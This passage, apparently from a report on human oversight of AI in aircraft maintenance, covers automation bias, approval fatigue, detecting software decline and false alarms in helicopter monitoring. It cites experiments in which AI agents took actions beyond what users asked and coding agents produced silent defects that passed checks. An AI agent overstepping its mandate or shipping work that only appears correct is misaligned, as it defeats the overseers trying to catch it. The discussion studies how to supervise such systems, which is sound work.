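Records can also hide the problem. Maintainers told Hockley and Lacey that colleagues under-reported fault-free results, sometimes by writing "tested satis" instead of using the proper code. Staff below the rank of corporal generally couldn't look up an aircraft's fault history, so they sometimes repeated a repair that had already failed, and the repeat went into the records as a successful fix. These findings come from interviews in one air force, and many of the junior staff answered "don't know". However, Hockley and Lacey report that research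 in civil airlines found similar problems with tests, manuals and time pressure.

One workshop kept a local database of how often each unit had come in, what staff did to it, and how many hours it ran between visits. This let them identify rogue units and take them out of circulation. A supervisor of AI advice needs the same kind of record, with the software's recommendation and version listed for each serial number. Without it, a monthly total of "successful predictions" depends on both the quality of the software and the condition of the spare units, and the supervisor can't separate the two.

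### Why a decline can go unnoticed

Even with perfect records, a supervisor may see too few failures to tell whether the software has got worse. Suppose 20 pumps in a fleet begin to fail each year, and the software catches 90 per cent of them. It misses 2 a year on average. If its catch rate falls to 80 per cent, the average rises to 4, but a supervisor who sees only the yearly count may not notice, because the count also varies by chance.

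The count varies by luck from year to year. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when events happen independently of each other at a steady average rate. If the average is $\lambda$, the chance of exactly $k$ misses is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{k}}{k!}$$

Here $e$ is about 2.718, and $k!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $k$ (with $0!$ equal to 1). For an average of 2, the chance of a year with no misses is $e^{-2}$, or 13.5 per cent. The same formula gives the other chances.

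| Misses in one year | Chance if the software catches 90% (average 2) | Chance if it catches 80% (average 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| 4 or more | 14.3% | 56.7% |

The last row is 100 per cent minus the total of the rows above it. Even with no decline, four or more misses would occur in about 14 per cent of years, or one year in seven, so a supervisor who saw four could reasonably put them down to bad luck. Overlooking a real decline is the more worrying mistake, because software that had declined to 80 per cent would still have three or fewer misses in 43 per cent of years.

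Waiting for more outcomes helps a supervisor detect a decline, but the evidence builds slowly. Over three years the sound tool should miss 6 failures, and it would miss 12 or more only about 2 per cent of the time, so 12 misses are strong evidence of a decline. But the weaker tool misses 12 on average, and would reach that number in only about 54 per cent of three-year periods. If the supervisor acts at nine misses instead, the chance of catching the decline rises to about 84 per cent, but so does the chance of wrongly concluding that a sound tool has declined, to about 15 per cent. By the end of the three years, the weaker tool will have missed about six more failures than the sound one.

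The calculation makes the supervisor's task look easier than it is in some ways. It assumes that misses are independent, but one faulty batch of sensors could cause several together. It also assumes that someone recognises every miss, but a mechanic might replace a failing pump at a routine check without anyone noticing that the software had given no warning. The choice of formula matters less. If exactly 20 pumps began to fail every year, the binomial distribution would be correct, and the chance of four or more misses would be 13 per cent instead of 14.

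Dangerous failures are rarer still. If software lets one through every ten years on average and that rate then doubles, there is still a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in the next five years. A clean record on the worst outcomes, which is the record managers are most likely to quote, is therefore very weak evidence that the software has not become worse.

Pooling data across airlines is the best way to detect a decline in the software's performance. Ten similar fleets using the same software would average 20 misses a year in total, and the chance of 40 or more without a decline is less than one in 10,000. A manufacturer or vendor could detect in one year a decline that a single airline might not establish in three, provided that the airlines share data on their misses and define them in the same way.

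### EASA's corrosion planner

Most operators inspect for corrosion at fixed intervals, which planners already adjust from time to time based on how severe the corrosion was. This feedback is slow but fairly complete, because every area is inspected in turn, regardless of what anyone expects to find there.

EASA's corrosion model would replace those intervals with a separate inspection time for each area of each aircraft. The CAMO would build a full service history of every aircraft, partly from data sent by satellite link, and the model would compare it with the histories of other aircraft. The planner would try to inspect each area while the aircraft was still airworthy, a finding was likely and the repair was still economic. Waiting longer to inspect low-risk areas would save money and time on the ground, and avoid some of the damage people cause when they open up a structure to inspect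 it.

EASA says that weekly reports and threshold warnings each have advantages, that an operator could combine them, and that the choice determines whether the tool counts as Level 1A or 1B. Weekly reports would give a planner much more to read. A fleet of 100 aircraft with 200 monitored areas each would produce 20,000 entries a week, which would take about 55 hours to read at ten seconds an entry. The planner would instead sort the entries by risk and read only those at the top, which is close to having warnings only.

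The weekly report is still worth keeping, because it records what the model predicted for areas below the threshold. When an inspector later finds corrosion in one of those areas, the planner can look up the forecast and see how wrong it was and for how long. With warnings alone, the planner would know only that there was no warning. The combination EASA mentions therefore seems best, with warnings to direct attention and reports to check the model.

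In a first version, EASA expects the planner to make the final decision, because moving an inspection depends on where the aircraft is, whether a hangar is free, how hard the area is to reach, and which other tasks could share the same opening. The fully automatic version, at Level 3A, would be possible only if these factors could be ignored. That condition is hard to meet, though less so than when EASA published the example in 2024, because planning tools now handle some of these constraints. People would still carry out the inspections, and EASA notes that they could refuse one.

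Corrosion inspections provide better feedback than pump replacements, because inspectors see the real condition of the area. They can judge from the amount of damage whether they came too early or too late. But under automatic scheduling, the model's ratings would also determine where people look. Inspectors would seldom open areas rated as low risk, so they would find little evidence of the model's errors there, and retraining it on their findings could reinforce those errors. The share of inspections that found corrosion might well rise, and a planner who watched only that figure would take it for success while corrosion spread in unopened areas. Keeping some inspections at fixed intervals or choosing some areas at random would restore part of the missing evidence.

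### Whether approving every step works better

The main argument against having a person approve everything is that people can't keep it up, even if approval seems safer when results are this unreliable. Reviewing 600 drone photographs of an aircraft at ten seconds each would take 100 minutes, while LATAM reports a 40-minute inspection. To keep pace with the drone, the reviewer would have about four seconds for each photograph.

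Developers of AI agents have run into the same difficulty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both identify "approval fatigue" as a core weakness, in which users get used to confirmation prompts and approve actions without scrutiny. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. But they argue that reviewing only the outputs also misses errors, and that people need better support while the system is running.

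Experienced users seem to move towards monitoring of their own accord. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarises Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Resilient Cyber interprets this as a deliberate change of strategy, whereas The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts more weight on how small the rise in interruptions is. Neither interpretation establishes whether the users interrupted at the right moments.

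In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found some support for step-by-step approval. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The first group blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the overreach than the second (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points).

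This is evidence against the idea that constant approval is useless, but it doesn't cleanly compare approval with outcome monitoring. People in the rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still approved most actions one at a time. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in that group. The number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but people were no more careful with the ones that remained. Yan's counts imply that the approve-everything group still let through roughly 40 per cent of the overreach.

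People who review finished work can do badly too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each do six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed just 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A passed check gave people a reason to stop looking, much as a pump that hasn't failed yet does.

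Seeing the results of their work may have helped participants catch silent defects. They fixed 10 of 36 in the first three tasks, and 18 of 35 after the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed. Practice could explain some of this improvement, because every group saw the results. Alertness also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a maintenance supervisor may review hundreds of correct results between failures.

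The participants in these studies were programmers or people running simulated errands, not aircraft maintenance engineers, and the researchers knew the right answer to every task and could reveal it within the hour. An airline may wait months for a result and still be unsure what it means, so outcome monitoring will probably work less well for airlines than the coding research suggests. But licensed engineers have far more training for their work than most of these participants had for theirs, and in the coding experiment, the more skilled programmers caught more silent defects.

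### Which decisions suit outcome monitoring

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners choose whether to set limits beforehand, follow the agent as it works or review the result afterwards, depending on risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure. An airline can do the same. Outcome monitoring suits decisions that are reversible, show their errors soon and do little harm when wrong. The table applies these three criteria to some maintenance decisions, based on the reasoning above rather than on trials in airlines.

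| Decision by the software | Can people reverse it? | When does an error show? | Worst likely result | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign engineers to tomorrow's aircraft | Yes, until the shift starts | The same day | A delay | Outcome monitoring |
| Assemble a warranty claim | Usually | Within weeks | Lost money | Outcome monitoring |
| Bring a corrosion inspection forward | Yes, until someone opens the area | At the inspection | Wasted work and access damage | Outcome monitoring, with a count of clean areas |
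| Replace a pump early, with scheduled inspections unchanged | Only by doing the work again | When the workshop reports, if at all | Cost, or a mistake in fitting the new pump | Outcome monitoring, if workshop reports come back |
| Put off a corrosion inspection | Yes, but the damage keeps growing | After months or years | Serious structural damage | Step-by-step approval |
| Mark a rudder panel as clean | Yes, until the aircraft flies | At the next inspection, or at failure | Structural failure | Step-by-step approval |
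| Drop a scheduled gearbox inspection | Yes, until a fault develops | Possibly only at failure | Loss of the aircraft | Step-by-step approval, with proof beforehand |

The two corrosion entries involve the same model and the same kind of inspection. If the software moves an inspection earlier unnecessarily, the airline pays for it and discovers the mistake when the panel comes off. If the software wrongly postpones one, nobody discovers the mistake until much later. An airline could therefore let the software move inspections earlier without approval, within a budget, and require a planner to approve every postponement.

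That would leave the planner with fewer decisions to approve, but fewer prompts didn't make the people in Yan's experiment more careful. To judge each postponement, the planner would also need enough time and the area's inspection history.

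## Why people accept wrong advice from a machine

A planner who has to approve a postponed corrosion inspection usually sees the software's recommendation before looking into the area's history. Similarly, an inspector may read a thermography image that the tool has already marked. A confident recommendation gives them a reason not to check for themselves, even when they have the time and good records to do so. Psychologists have measured this effect since the early 1990s, mostly with volunteers at simple flight simulators, but also with pilots, radiologists and trainee inspectors.

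### Two habits and two kinds of error

*Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence. For example, a diagnostic tool might give a mechanic a ranked list of likely faults, and the mechanic might replace the pressure sensor at the top without reading the aircraft's fault history. The sensor may well be faulty, but the mechanic has replaced it without diagnosing the fault.

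*Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. A planner is complacent if they still read only the highest-risk entries in the weekly report after the corrosion model has been wrong about cargo floors several times this year. Complacency affects how a person monitors a system over time, unlike automation bias, which affects how they handle a single piece of advice.

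Either habit can lead to an *omission error*, which means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. An inspector makes one by passing a wet rudder panel because the tool put no mark on the image. A *commission error* means following wrong advice despite available contrary evidence. An inspector makes one by accepting the tool's label of the wet patch as an old repair when the records show no repair to that panel. Commission errors can leave a defect in place, as this one does, or cause unnecessary work, such as replacing a healthy pump.

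Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias separately. In her doctoral dissertation, *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) explains that work on complacency dealt with people supervising control systems, while work on automation bias dealt with people using decision aids. The experiments she reviews make this division less clear, because omission errors and some commission errors both come from too little checking.

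A researcher can't tell from a missed defect which habit caused it, or whether either did, since inspectors also miss defects without any software. To find out, the researcher has to compare people with and without the aid on the same cases.

### Experiments with and without an aid

Much of the later work on complacency builds on an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Volunteers in a simple flight simulation handled tracking and fuel management by hand while automation watched the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The volunteers had to notice when the automation failed to correct one. For some, the automation's reliability stayed constant, and for others it kept switching between high and low. Volunteers whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer of the failures. People were good at catching failures when they had only the gauges to watch.

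Whether the constant reliability was high or low seems to have mattered less. People caught more failures when it was low, but Bertović notes that the difference was not statistically significant. People checked poorly when performance was steady, whether it was good or mediocre. A maintenance tool whose model stays fixed in service may well look just as steady to its user.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had volunteers who were not pilots fly a simulated flight. Some had a decision aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, while others did the monitoring themselves. According to Bertović's summary, people with the aid detected 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, while people without it detected 97 per cent of those events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, 65 per cent of its users followed the recommendation, even though other information contradicted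 it.

These numbers describe the moments when the aid was wrong, so they don't show whether it did more harm than good overall. The task was also easy by hand, and a score of 97 per cent left little for an aid to improve. Inspectors looking for water or fine cracks miss much more than 3 per cent in some conditions, so software has more room to help.

In another experiment, by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), up to half of the people working with an aid failed to notice an error it made. Only one person doing the same task by hand made the same error.

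How the aid fails also matters. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people get used to correct advice in a simulated process-control task. Then, without warning, the aid gave either wrong advice or none. Missing advice slowed people down and made them somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more. A diagnostic tool that crashes is therefore probably safer than one that names the wrong part. The distinction between wrong and missing advice is less clear for image tools. If the tool processes an image and marks nothing, the inspector will take this, unlike a blank screen, as advice that the panel is sound.

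Reading thermography images is more like reading mammograms than flying a simulator. Alberdi and other researchers (2004) gave experienced film readers 60 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The software marked 10 of the 30 cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 11, and left 9 unmarked. On the 20 cancers it failed to mark correctly, readers who saw the software's marks did significantly worse than readers who did not. So the effect extends to trained people searching real images. But the test was harsh, because the software failed on two-thirds of the cancers and cancer was far more common than in ordinary screening.

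### Why people check less

The simplest proposed explanation is that accepting the advice saves effort. A mechanic might need ten minutes to read a fault history but only a few seconds to read the top line of a list. Mosier and Skitka, who introduced the term automation bias in 1996, described the machine's cue as a mental shortcut that replaces a careful search. Bertović adds that the shortcut is very efficient as long as the aid is accurate. People who take it usually save time and get the right answer, so they have reason to take it again.

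*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. This agrees with the 1993 result that people with only gauges to watch did well. An inspector with one image to read and nothing else to do may check it properly even with a trusted tool, but may not do so on a night shift with three aircraft waiting and a planner on the phone.

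Trust from past reliability makes the shift of attention worse. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, a person moves some attention away from the automated task, and nothing bad happens because the automation is usually right. The shift then seems sensible, so the person moves a little more attention away next time. This continues, without any deliberate decision to stop checking, until the automation fails. By then the person may no longer be looking at the information that would reveal the failure.

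The two researchers argue on this basis that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same process, which centres on attention. Their account also covers people who look at the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. These people look at the right line of the record but have already made up their minds. A log of which pages an inspector opened is therefore weak evidence of careful checking.

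Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that errors are often wrongly attributed to complacency, and that many come from the complicated way people make decisions under uncertainty. How a person uses the computer depends on the particular case, the person's skill and the design of the tool. For example, an inspector might study a faint patch for a full minute, be unable to decide whether it is water, and pass the panel partly because the tool has not marked it. This inspector has checked thoroughly, and giving some weight to the lack of a mark is reasonable if the tool is good, but the panel may still be wet.

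If inattention caused the error, a longer look might have prevented it, but the inspector in this example had already taken one. Experimental averages can't easily separate the two explanations, because both predict that people will miss more of the defects that the software missed.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* simulates complacency with a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the links between them. The model reproduces the basic complacency effect, the effect of variable reliability, and the benefit of handing control back to the person from time to time. Such a network has no attitude to its work, so complacency need not be a sign of laziness or a poor sense of duty. However, people may not produce these results in the same way as the model.

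The last proposed cause is shared responsibility. Laboratory studies have found that people sometimes work less hard when they believe a partner is doing the same task in parallel, an effect psychologists call *social loafing*. Similarly, an inspector might search less hard because the software is searching too.

Bertović tested whether inspectors do worse when they share the task with another person, rather than with a machine. Her participants were trainees, trainers and researchers in non-destructive testing who had little or no experience of evaluating this kind of data. In one experiment, they searched for defects both alone and as the first of two inspectors, knowing that someone might check their results. They found and sized defects equally well in both conditions.

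In the other experiment, participants checked the results of a previous inspector, which contained deliberate errors. Some were told that this inspector had many years of experience. Bertović expected them to check less carefully, but they did better than their predecessor on most measures. She suspects the predecessor's work was so poor that participants noticed and compensated for it. She had planned nine errors, but a later analysis found thirteen. The participants also worked anonymously and found the task interesting, unlike an engineer signing a card for a routine, repeated task.

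In inspection, the evidence for shared responsibility as a cause is weaker than the evidence for effort, attention and trust. However, Bertović cites a 1986 survey in which 66 per cent of inspectors thought it unlikely that they would find something a previous inspector had missed. An inspector who expects to find nothing has little motive to look hard, and that would apply equally after a software scan.

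### Whether experience, warnings or accountability help

Aircraft maintenance relies on licensed, experienced people, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experience does not protect against automation bias. They found automation bias and complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove complacency. The mammogram readers were experienced too. In a study of professional pilots that Bertović describes, those with more experience were less likely to detect problems that the automation had failed to report.

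Expertise still helps people find defects, as it did in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. A skilled inspector can recognise water that a novice would overlook, but skill doesn't guarantee that the inspector will look for it.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, training or instructions can't prevent automation bias either, and it affects teams as well as individuals. This casts doubt on the EU AI Act's approach of keeping overseers aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a breach of that duty would be hard to prove, because the correct answer to many decisions is unknown. Teaching an airline's inspectors about automation bias probably won't, by itself, make them catch more wet panels.

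Praise for the software can lead people to rely on it less. In one study by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who expected an aid to be nearly perfect were more likely to notice its obvious errors and then relied on it less. Subtle errors that go unnoticed don't reduce trust in this way.

Accountability affected automation bias in students but not in professional pilots. The researchers suggested that people who choose to become pilots already feel accountable, so a reminder adds nothing. If licensed engineers are similar, having to sign for the work may give them little extra motivation to question the software. Nobody seems to have tested this on engineers. There may be other good reasons for the law to require the signature, but the pilot study doesn't support relying on it to prevent automation bias.

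Gaube and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the conditions for effective human oversight of AI are not yet understood. They draw on decades of research on older automation, and warn that modern systems are harder to understand and that their performance can change.

### The closest evidence to the hangar

Of Bertović's studies, the third comes closest to the situation of an inspector using an image tool. Its background was the inspection of canisters for spent nuclear fuel. Engineers have developed software for this work that lists possible defects in the welds, with their locations and sizes, and the inspector is supposed to check the list before reporting the findings. This is almost the same division of work as in EASA's thermography case.

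Bertović had trainees detect and size defects using an automated aid that sometimes made errors. She varied what she told them about its reliability and recorded how often they verified its results and how often they agreed with its errors. Telling them that the aid was highly reliable did not change how reliable they thought it was. They still accepted some of its errors, which she attributes to reduced checking and a low willingness to take risks. Perhaps agreeing with the aid felt like the cautious choice, although one might expect cautious people to check more.

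The trainees also rejected some of the aid's correct results, mostly on the size of defects, possibly because they had misunderstood the task. Together, these errors made trainees using the aid less reliable at sizing defects than the aid alone.

This study supports the view that automation bias occurs in inspection, but it is one experiment in another industry with people who were new to the task. Certified inspectors know the structures and their typical defects far better. They also do the job every week for years, so trust has much more time to build up than in a single experiment.

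Bertović's first study, a structured review of what could go wrong in an inspection, recorded signs of this trust among practitioners. They gave eddy current testing a lower risk rating because they believed it was capable and reliable, although nobody had yet measured how well people used it. This method finds flaws through disturbances in an electric current, and software for detecting defects with it already existed.

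EASA's thermography case concerns aircraft maintenance, but it describes possible risks rather than experimental results. EASA expects very confident inspectors to check less thoroughly, which would lead to omission errors. It also warns that the tool may bias an inspector's final decision by classifying a detail in the image as harmless, which could lead to a commission error.

EASA responds that the inspector still makes the final decision and that maintenance organisations already have safety management systems to deal with human error. That is true, but these systems rely on people noticing and reporting problems. If an inspector passes a wet panel because the image was clean, nobody reports the mistake.

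An organisation would also have difficulty proving that the tool works. European rules already let it replace the equipment the manufacturer specifies if it can verify that the replacement is equivalent. EASA reads this as implicitly allowing AI tools with an equivalent ability to detect damage. But the organisation would calibrate the tool on the manufacturer's samples, which are test pieces with artificial defects.

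Tests on artificial defects can overstate how well software detects real ones. The studies that Bertović reviews found detection rates of 94 per cent for ultrasound, 98.5 per cent for X-rays and 99 per cent for eddy current on artificial defects with simple shapes. On artificial X-ray defects made to resemble real ones, the rate was just over 91 per cent. Real defects have even more complex shapes and can be harder to detect. These studies date from 1998 to 2010, and today's software may do better, but the order of difficulty probably hasn't changed. A calibration test also measures the tool alone, while the airline will use it with a person who may be relying on it.

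To close this gap, researchers need to count how many seeded defects (known defects placed among the normal work) inspectors catch when the AI tool misses them. *Trust in AI in commercial aviation maintenance* surveyed maintainers about their trust in newly adopted AI tools. Their answers are useful, but they are a poor substitute for that count.

### What a second check adds

Suppose an airline examines 1,000 rudder panels that all contain water. An inspector working alone misses 200 of them (20 per cent), and the software misses 50 (5 per cent). Together they could miss more than the 10 panels (1 per cent) that multiplying the two rates gives. The figures are illustrative.

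The multiplication is correct only if the two checks are independent, so that the inspector is as good at finding the panels that the software missed as at finding any others. The general rule is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{software misses}) \times P(\text{inspector misses} \mid \text{software misses})$$

The upright bar means "given that". The last term is the share of the software's misses that the inspector also misses. If the two checks were independent, that share would be 20 per cent. If the inspector looks less carefully at unmarked images, it could be 60 per cent, and the pair would miss $0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.03$, or 3 per cent.

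| Who checks the 1,000 wet panels | Panels missed |
|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 200 |
| Software alone | 50 |
| Both, with independent checks | 10 |
| Both, when the inspector misses 60% of what the software missed | 30 |
| Both, when the inspector always goes along with the software | 50 |

Of the 50 panels that the software missed, the inspector finds 20 instead of 40. The pair therefore misses 30 panels, three times as many as the airline would expect from two independent checks. An organisation therefore can't count the inspector as a second barrier of full strength. This is relevant to EASA's suggestion that a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output.

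Together, the inspector and the software still miss only 30 wet panels, far fewer than the 200 the inspector would miss alone. Even if the inspector caught nothing the software missed, only 50 would go undetected. Automation bias weakens the claim that the inspector and the software provide two layers of protection, but it doesn't make the tool a bad purchase.

That conclusion depends on the software missing only 5 per cent of defects. Suppose the tool meets a new kind of composite repair and misses half of the wet panels that have it. If the inspector still misses 60 per cent of what the software missed, the pair will miss 30 per cent of these panels, compared with 20 per cent for the inspector alone. With these figures, the tool makes inspection worse for any kind of defect it misses more than a third of the time, which can happen even if it misses only 5 per cent overall. In the mammogram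 experiment the software's miss rate was well above a third, which may be why its prompts look so harmful.

Bias also may not account for the whole 60 per cent. Software and people may both struggle with the same faint, irregular patches, so an inspector who never saw the tool's output might still miss many of the panels that the software missed. An airline could test this by giving the same images to inspectors with and without the tool's marks. If inspectors missed 60 per cent of these panels with the marks and 40 per cent without them, the marks would account for only 20 points, and the other 40 would come from panels that are hard for everybody.

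### Whether it is wrong to rely on a good tool

An inspector who relies on such software is arguably behaving rationally. At the base rate of 4 wet panels per 1,000, about 20 panels in 5,000 would be wet. Software with a 5 per cent miss rate would mark 19 of them. To find the last one, the inspector would have to search nearly 5,000 unmarked images. At five minutes each, that would take roughly 400 hours, and the inspector might still overlook the panel.

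Moray (2003) argued that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because a person who divides their attention perfectly between several tasks will still miss some failures. Anyone alleging complacency would need to know how much checking was right in the circumstances and show that the person did less. Many experiments count missed failures without doing this.

The objection is a good defence of the inspector, but not of the airline's claim to have two independent checks. If it is sensible for the inspector to give unmarked images only a quick look, the airline should count that check as a quick look. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what a missed defect would do. Four hundred hours is too long to spend finding a worn seat cover. It might be justified for a crack that could bring down an aircraft, although a better tool or a second scanning method would probably find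 the crack with less work.

Relying on software is also rational only if people know roughly how reliable it is. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. In some of the experiments that Bertović reviews, people trusted unreliable aids less. In another, by Dzindolet and colleagues, they relied too much on the aid whether it was 60, 75 or 90 per cent reliable. An inspector who sees only a few wet panels a year, and never hears about most of the missed ones, can hardly learn whether the tool catches 80 or 95 per cent of them.

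### Rejecting correct advice

People also make the opposite error, known as *disuse* or under-reliance, and reject correct advice. This was the more common problem in experiments on military target detection cited by Bertović, where 67 to 84 per cent of participants underused a helpful aid. A later study found 55 to 84 per cent. People tended to rely on their own judgement after seeing the aid fail, especially on something easy. An inspector who has seen the tool mark a rivet as damage may doubt the next mark, even if the software is better than the inspector at finding water.

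In maintenance, rejecting correct advice can leave a dangerous defect in place. Suppose the software correctly measures a wet area in a panel as 30 millimetres across, which is over the limit of 25, but the inspector decides that the true size is 20 and returns the panel to service. Bertović's trainees overruled their aid on this sort of judgement.

The calculation for the rudder panels assumed that the inspector confirmed all 950 correct marks. If the inspector wrongly dismisses 5 per cent of them, the pair misses about 78 panels instead of 30. That is more than the 50 the software would miss alone, but still far fewer than the 200 the inspector would miss alone. Gaube and colleagues describe the goal as appropriate reliance, intervening when the AI is wrong and trusting it when it works well. They also warn that human oversight can introduce errors of its own.

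This makes it risky to judge a remedy only by how many of the software's mistakes people catch. Suppose a training course made inspectors so suspicious of the tool that their checks became fully independent. The inspectors and the software would then both miss 10 panels instead of 30. But dismissing 20 of the software's 950 correct marks out of the same suspicion would cancel that improvement.

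## False alarms and missed warnings in aircraft health monitoring

An inspector may dismiss a correct mark because earlier marks turned out to be nothing. A whole maintenance department can learn to dismiss alerts from a health monitoring system in the same way. Such a system checks thousands of parts, most of them healthy, so even a fairly accurate one can raise many more false alerts than true ones. In two investigations, the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) traced what engineers did with monitoring data before helicopters failed over the North Sea in 2009 and 2016. Both helicopters carried conventional monitoring systems, not AI, but an AI system would produce an alert through much the same steps.

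### From vibration to maintenance

Some of the gears, shafts and bearings that keep a helicopter in the air have no backup, so in 1999 the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) made vibration monitoring compulsory for passenger helicopters with more than nine passenger seats. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011) describes how the system worked on one such helicopter, registered G-REDL.

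Eighteen accelerometers measured vibration at intervals on the engines, gearboxes and shafts. The system took readings of the second-stage planet gears, which circle a central gear inside the main gearbox, every 30 minutes, and of their bearings every 45 minutes. It did this only in steady cruise, so that engineers could compare readings taken under similar conditions. Software then reduced each recording to *condition indicators*, numbers that measure the vibration's energy or how closely it matches the pattern of a known fault.

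A computer on the ground compared some of these numbers with thresholds, but only after someone had carried a data card to it from the helicopter, usually once a day. If a number rose above the amber threshold, an engineer had to look at related indicators and follow the trend. If it rose above the red threshold, the engineer had to investigate the part immediately. An engineer acknowledged the results of each flight and could ask the manufacturer for advice. The outcome might be an inspection, a new part or a period of closer monitoring.

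G-REDL also had magnetic chip detectors, which catch metal particles shed by damaged parts. A particle about 2.3 mm long could close an electrical circuit, and the system logged a warning if the circuit stayed closed for 15 seconds. The delay was meant to screen out loose particles.

Between 2004 and 2009, GE Aviation tested a newer method for the CAA, called advanced anomaly detection. It builds a statistical model of normal vibration from a fleet of gearboxes, then flags flights whose indicators, taken together, don't fit the model. By GE Aviation's own account, it was better than the older analysis at finding both helicopter problems and faulty sensors. Someone still has to set a threshold for how unusual the data must be before the system alerts an engineer.

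A monitoring system may give no alert because an indicator has no threshold. In the gearbox of the helicopter G-REDL, the epicyclic module, which held the planet gears, had 98 indicators. Only 18 had a threshold, and none of those was for a bearing, so a bearing could have vibrated at any level without setting off a vibration alert.

### Moving the threshold

The Sikorsky S-92A helicopter has a tool that compares vibration energy in the tail gearbox with a baseline of 200 readings from the same helicopter. According to the AAIB's *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018), the tool's limit was 1.75 times the baseline. After a review in 2015, Sikorsky raised the limit to 2.5 for users of its newer software, because a manufacturing problem, since resolved, had caused many false alerts. In January 2017, after the G-WNSR accident, the limit returned to 1.75. A reading of twice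 the baseline would have exceeded the limit before the increase and after January 2017, but not in between.

Raising a threshold can also delay a correct alert, because a rising indicator takes longer to reach it. European certification guidance, which the AAIB quotes, warns of this delay and adds that some gearbox fatigue cracks grow to failure in a relatively short time. The guidance suggests also tracking how fast an indicator is rising. An alert that comes after the last chance to inspect is effectively a miss, even if the software records it as a success.

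The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alerts that point to a real defect. It depends on the base rate $p$, the share of real faults that the system detects $s$, and the share of healthy parts that it wrongly flags $f$:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a system makes 10,000 component checks, 10 of which involve a real fault. It detects 90 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 2 per cent of healthy components. That gives 9 true alerts and about 200 false ones, so only about 4 per cent of alerts are real. Most alerts are false even though the system is reasonably good, because 2 per cent of the healthy components is far more than the total number of faulty ones.

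The table shows how the same system performs at other thresholds. The figures are illustrative and based on the assumption that readings from healthy and faulty parts follow bell curves of the same width, which overlap just enough to give the 90 and 2 per cent in the example.

| Threshold | Healthy parts wrongly flagged | Faults detected | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
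|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 95% | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |
| As in the example | 2% | 90% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Higher | 1% | 84% | 8.4 | 100 | 8% |
| Very high | 0.1% | 60% | 6 | 10 | 37% |

At the very high setting, engineers would probably think well of the system because more than a third of its alerts would be real, but it would also miss 4 faults in 10. An airline that judges a system by how few false alarms it raises will tend to raise the threshold. Only better measurement, which moves the two curves further apart, reduces both false alarms and missed faults.

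Whether 4 per cent is acceptable depends on how much work each alert creates, since engineers would have to investigate about 23 alerts to find one fault. That is a small amount of work to find a gearbox fault if each investigation only involves removing and inspecting a magnetic plug. But if engineers have to remove the gearbox each time, the operator will soon raise the alert threshold or stop responding.

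A second, independent test can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose engineers give the 209 flagged parts another test with the same error rates. About 8 faulty parts and 4 healthy ones would fail it, so two-thirds of the parts that failed both tests would be faulty. However, the second test would also clear about one faulty part.

The example also shows why people relax when there is no alert. About 9,791 checks produce no alert, and only one of those misses a fault. When a check produces no alert, the chance that the part has a fault falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000.

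### Acting on alerts and relaxing without them

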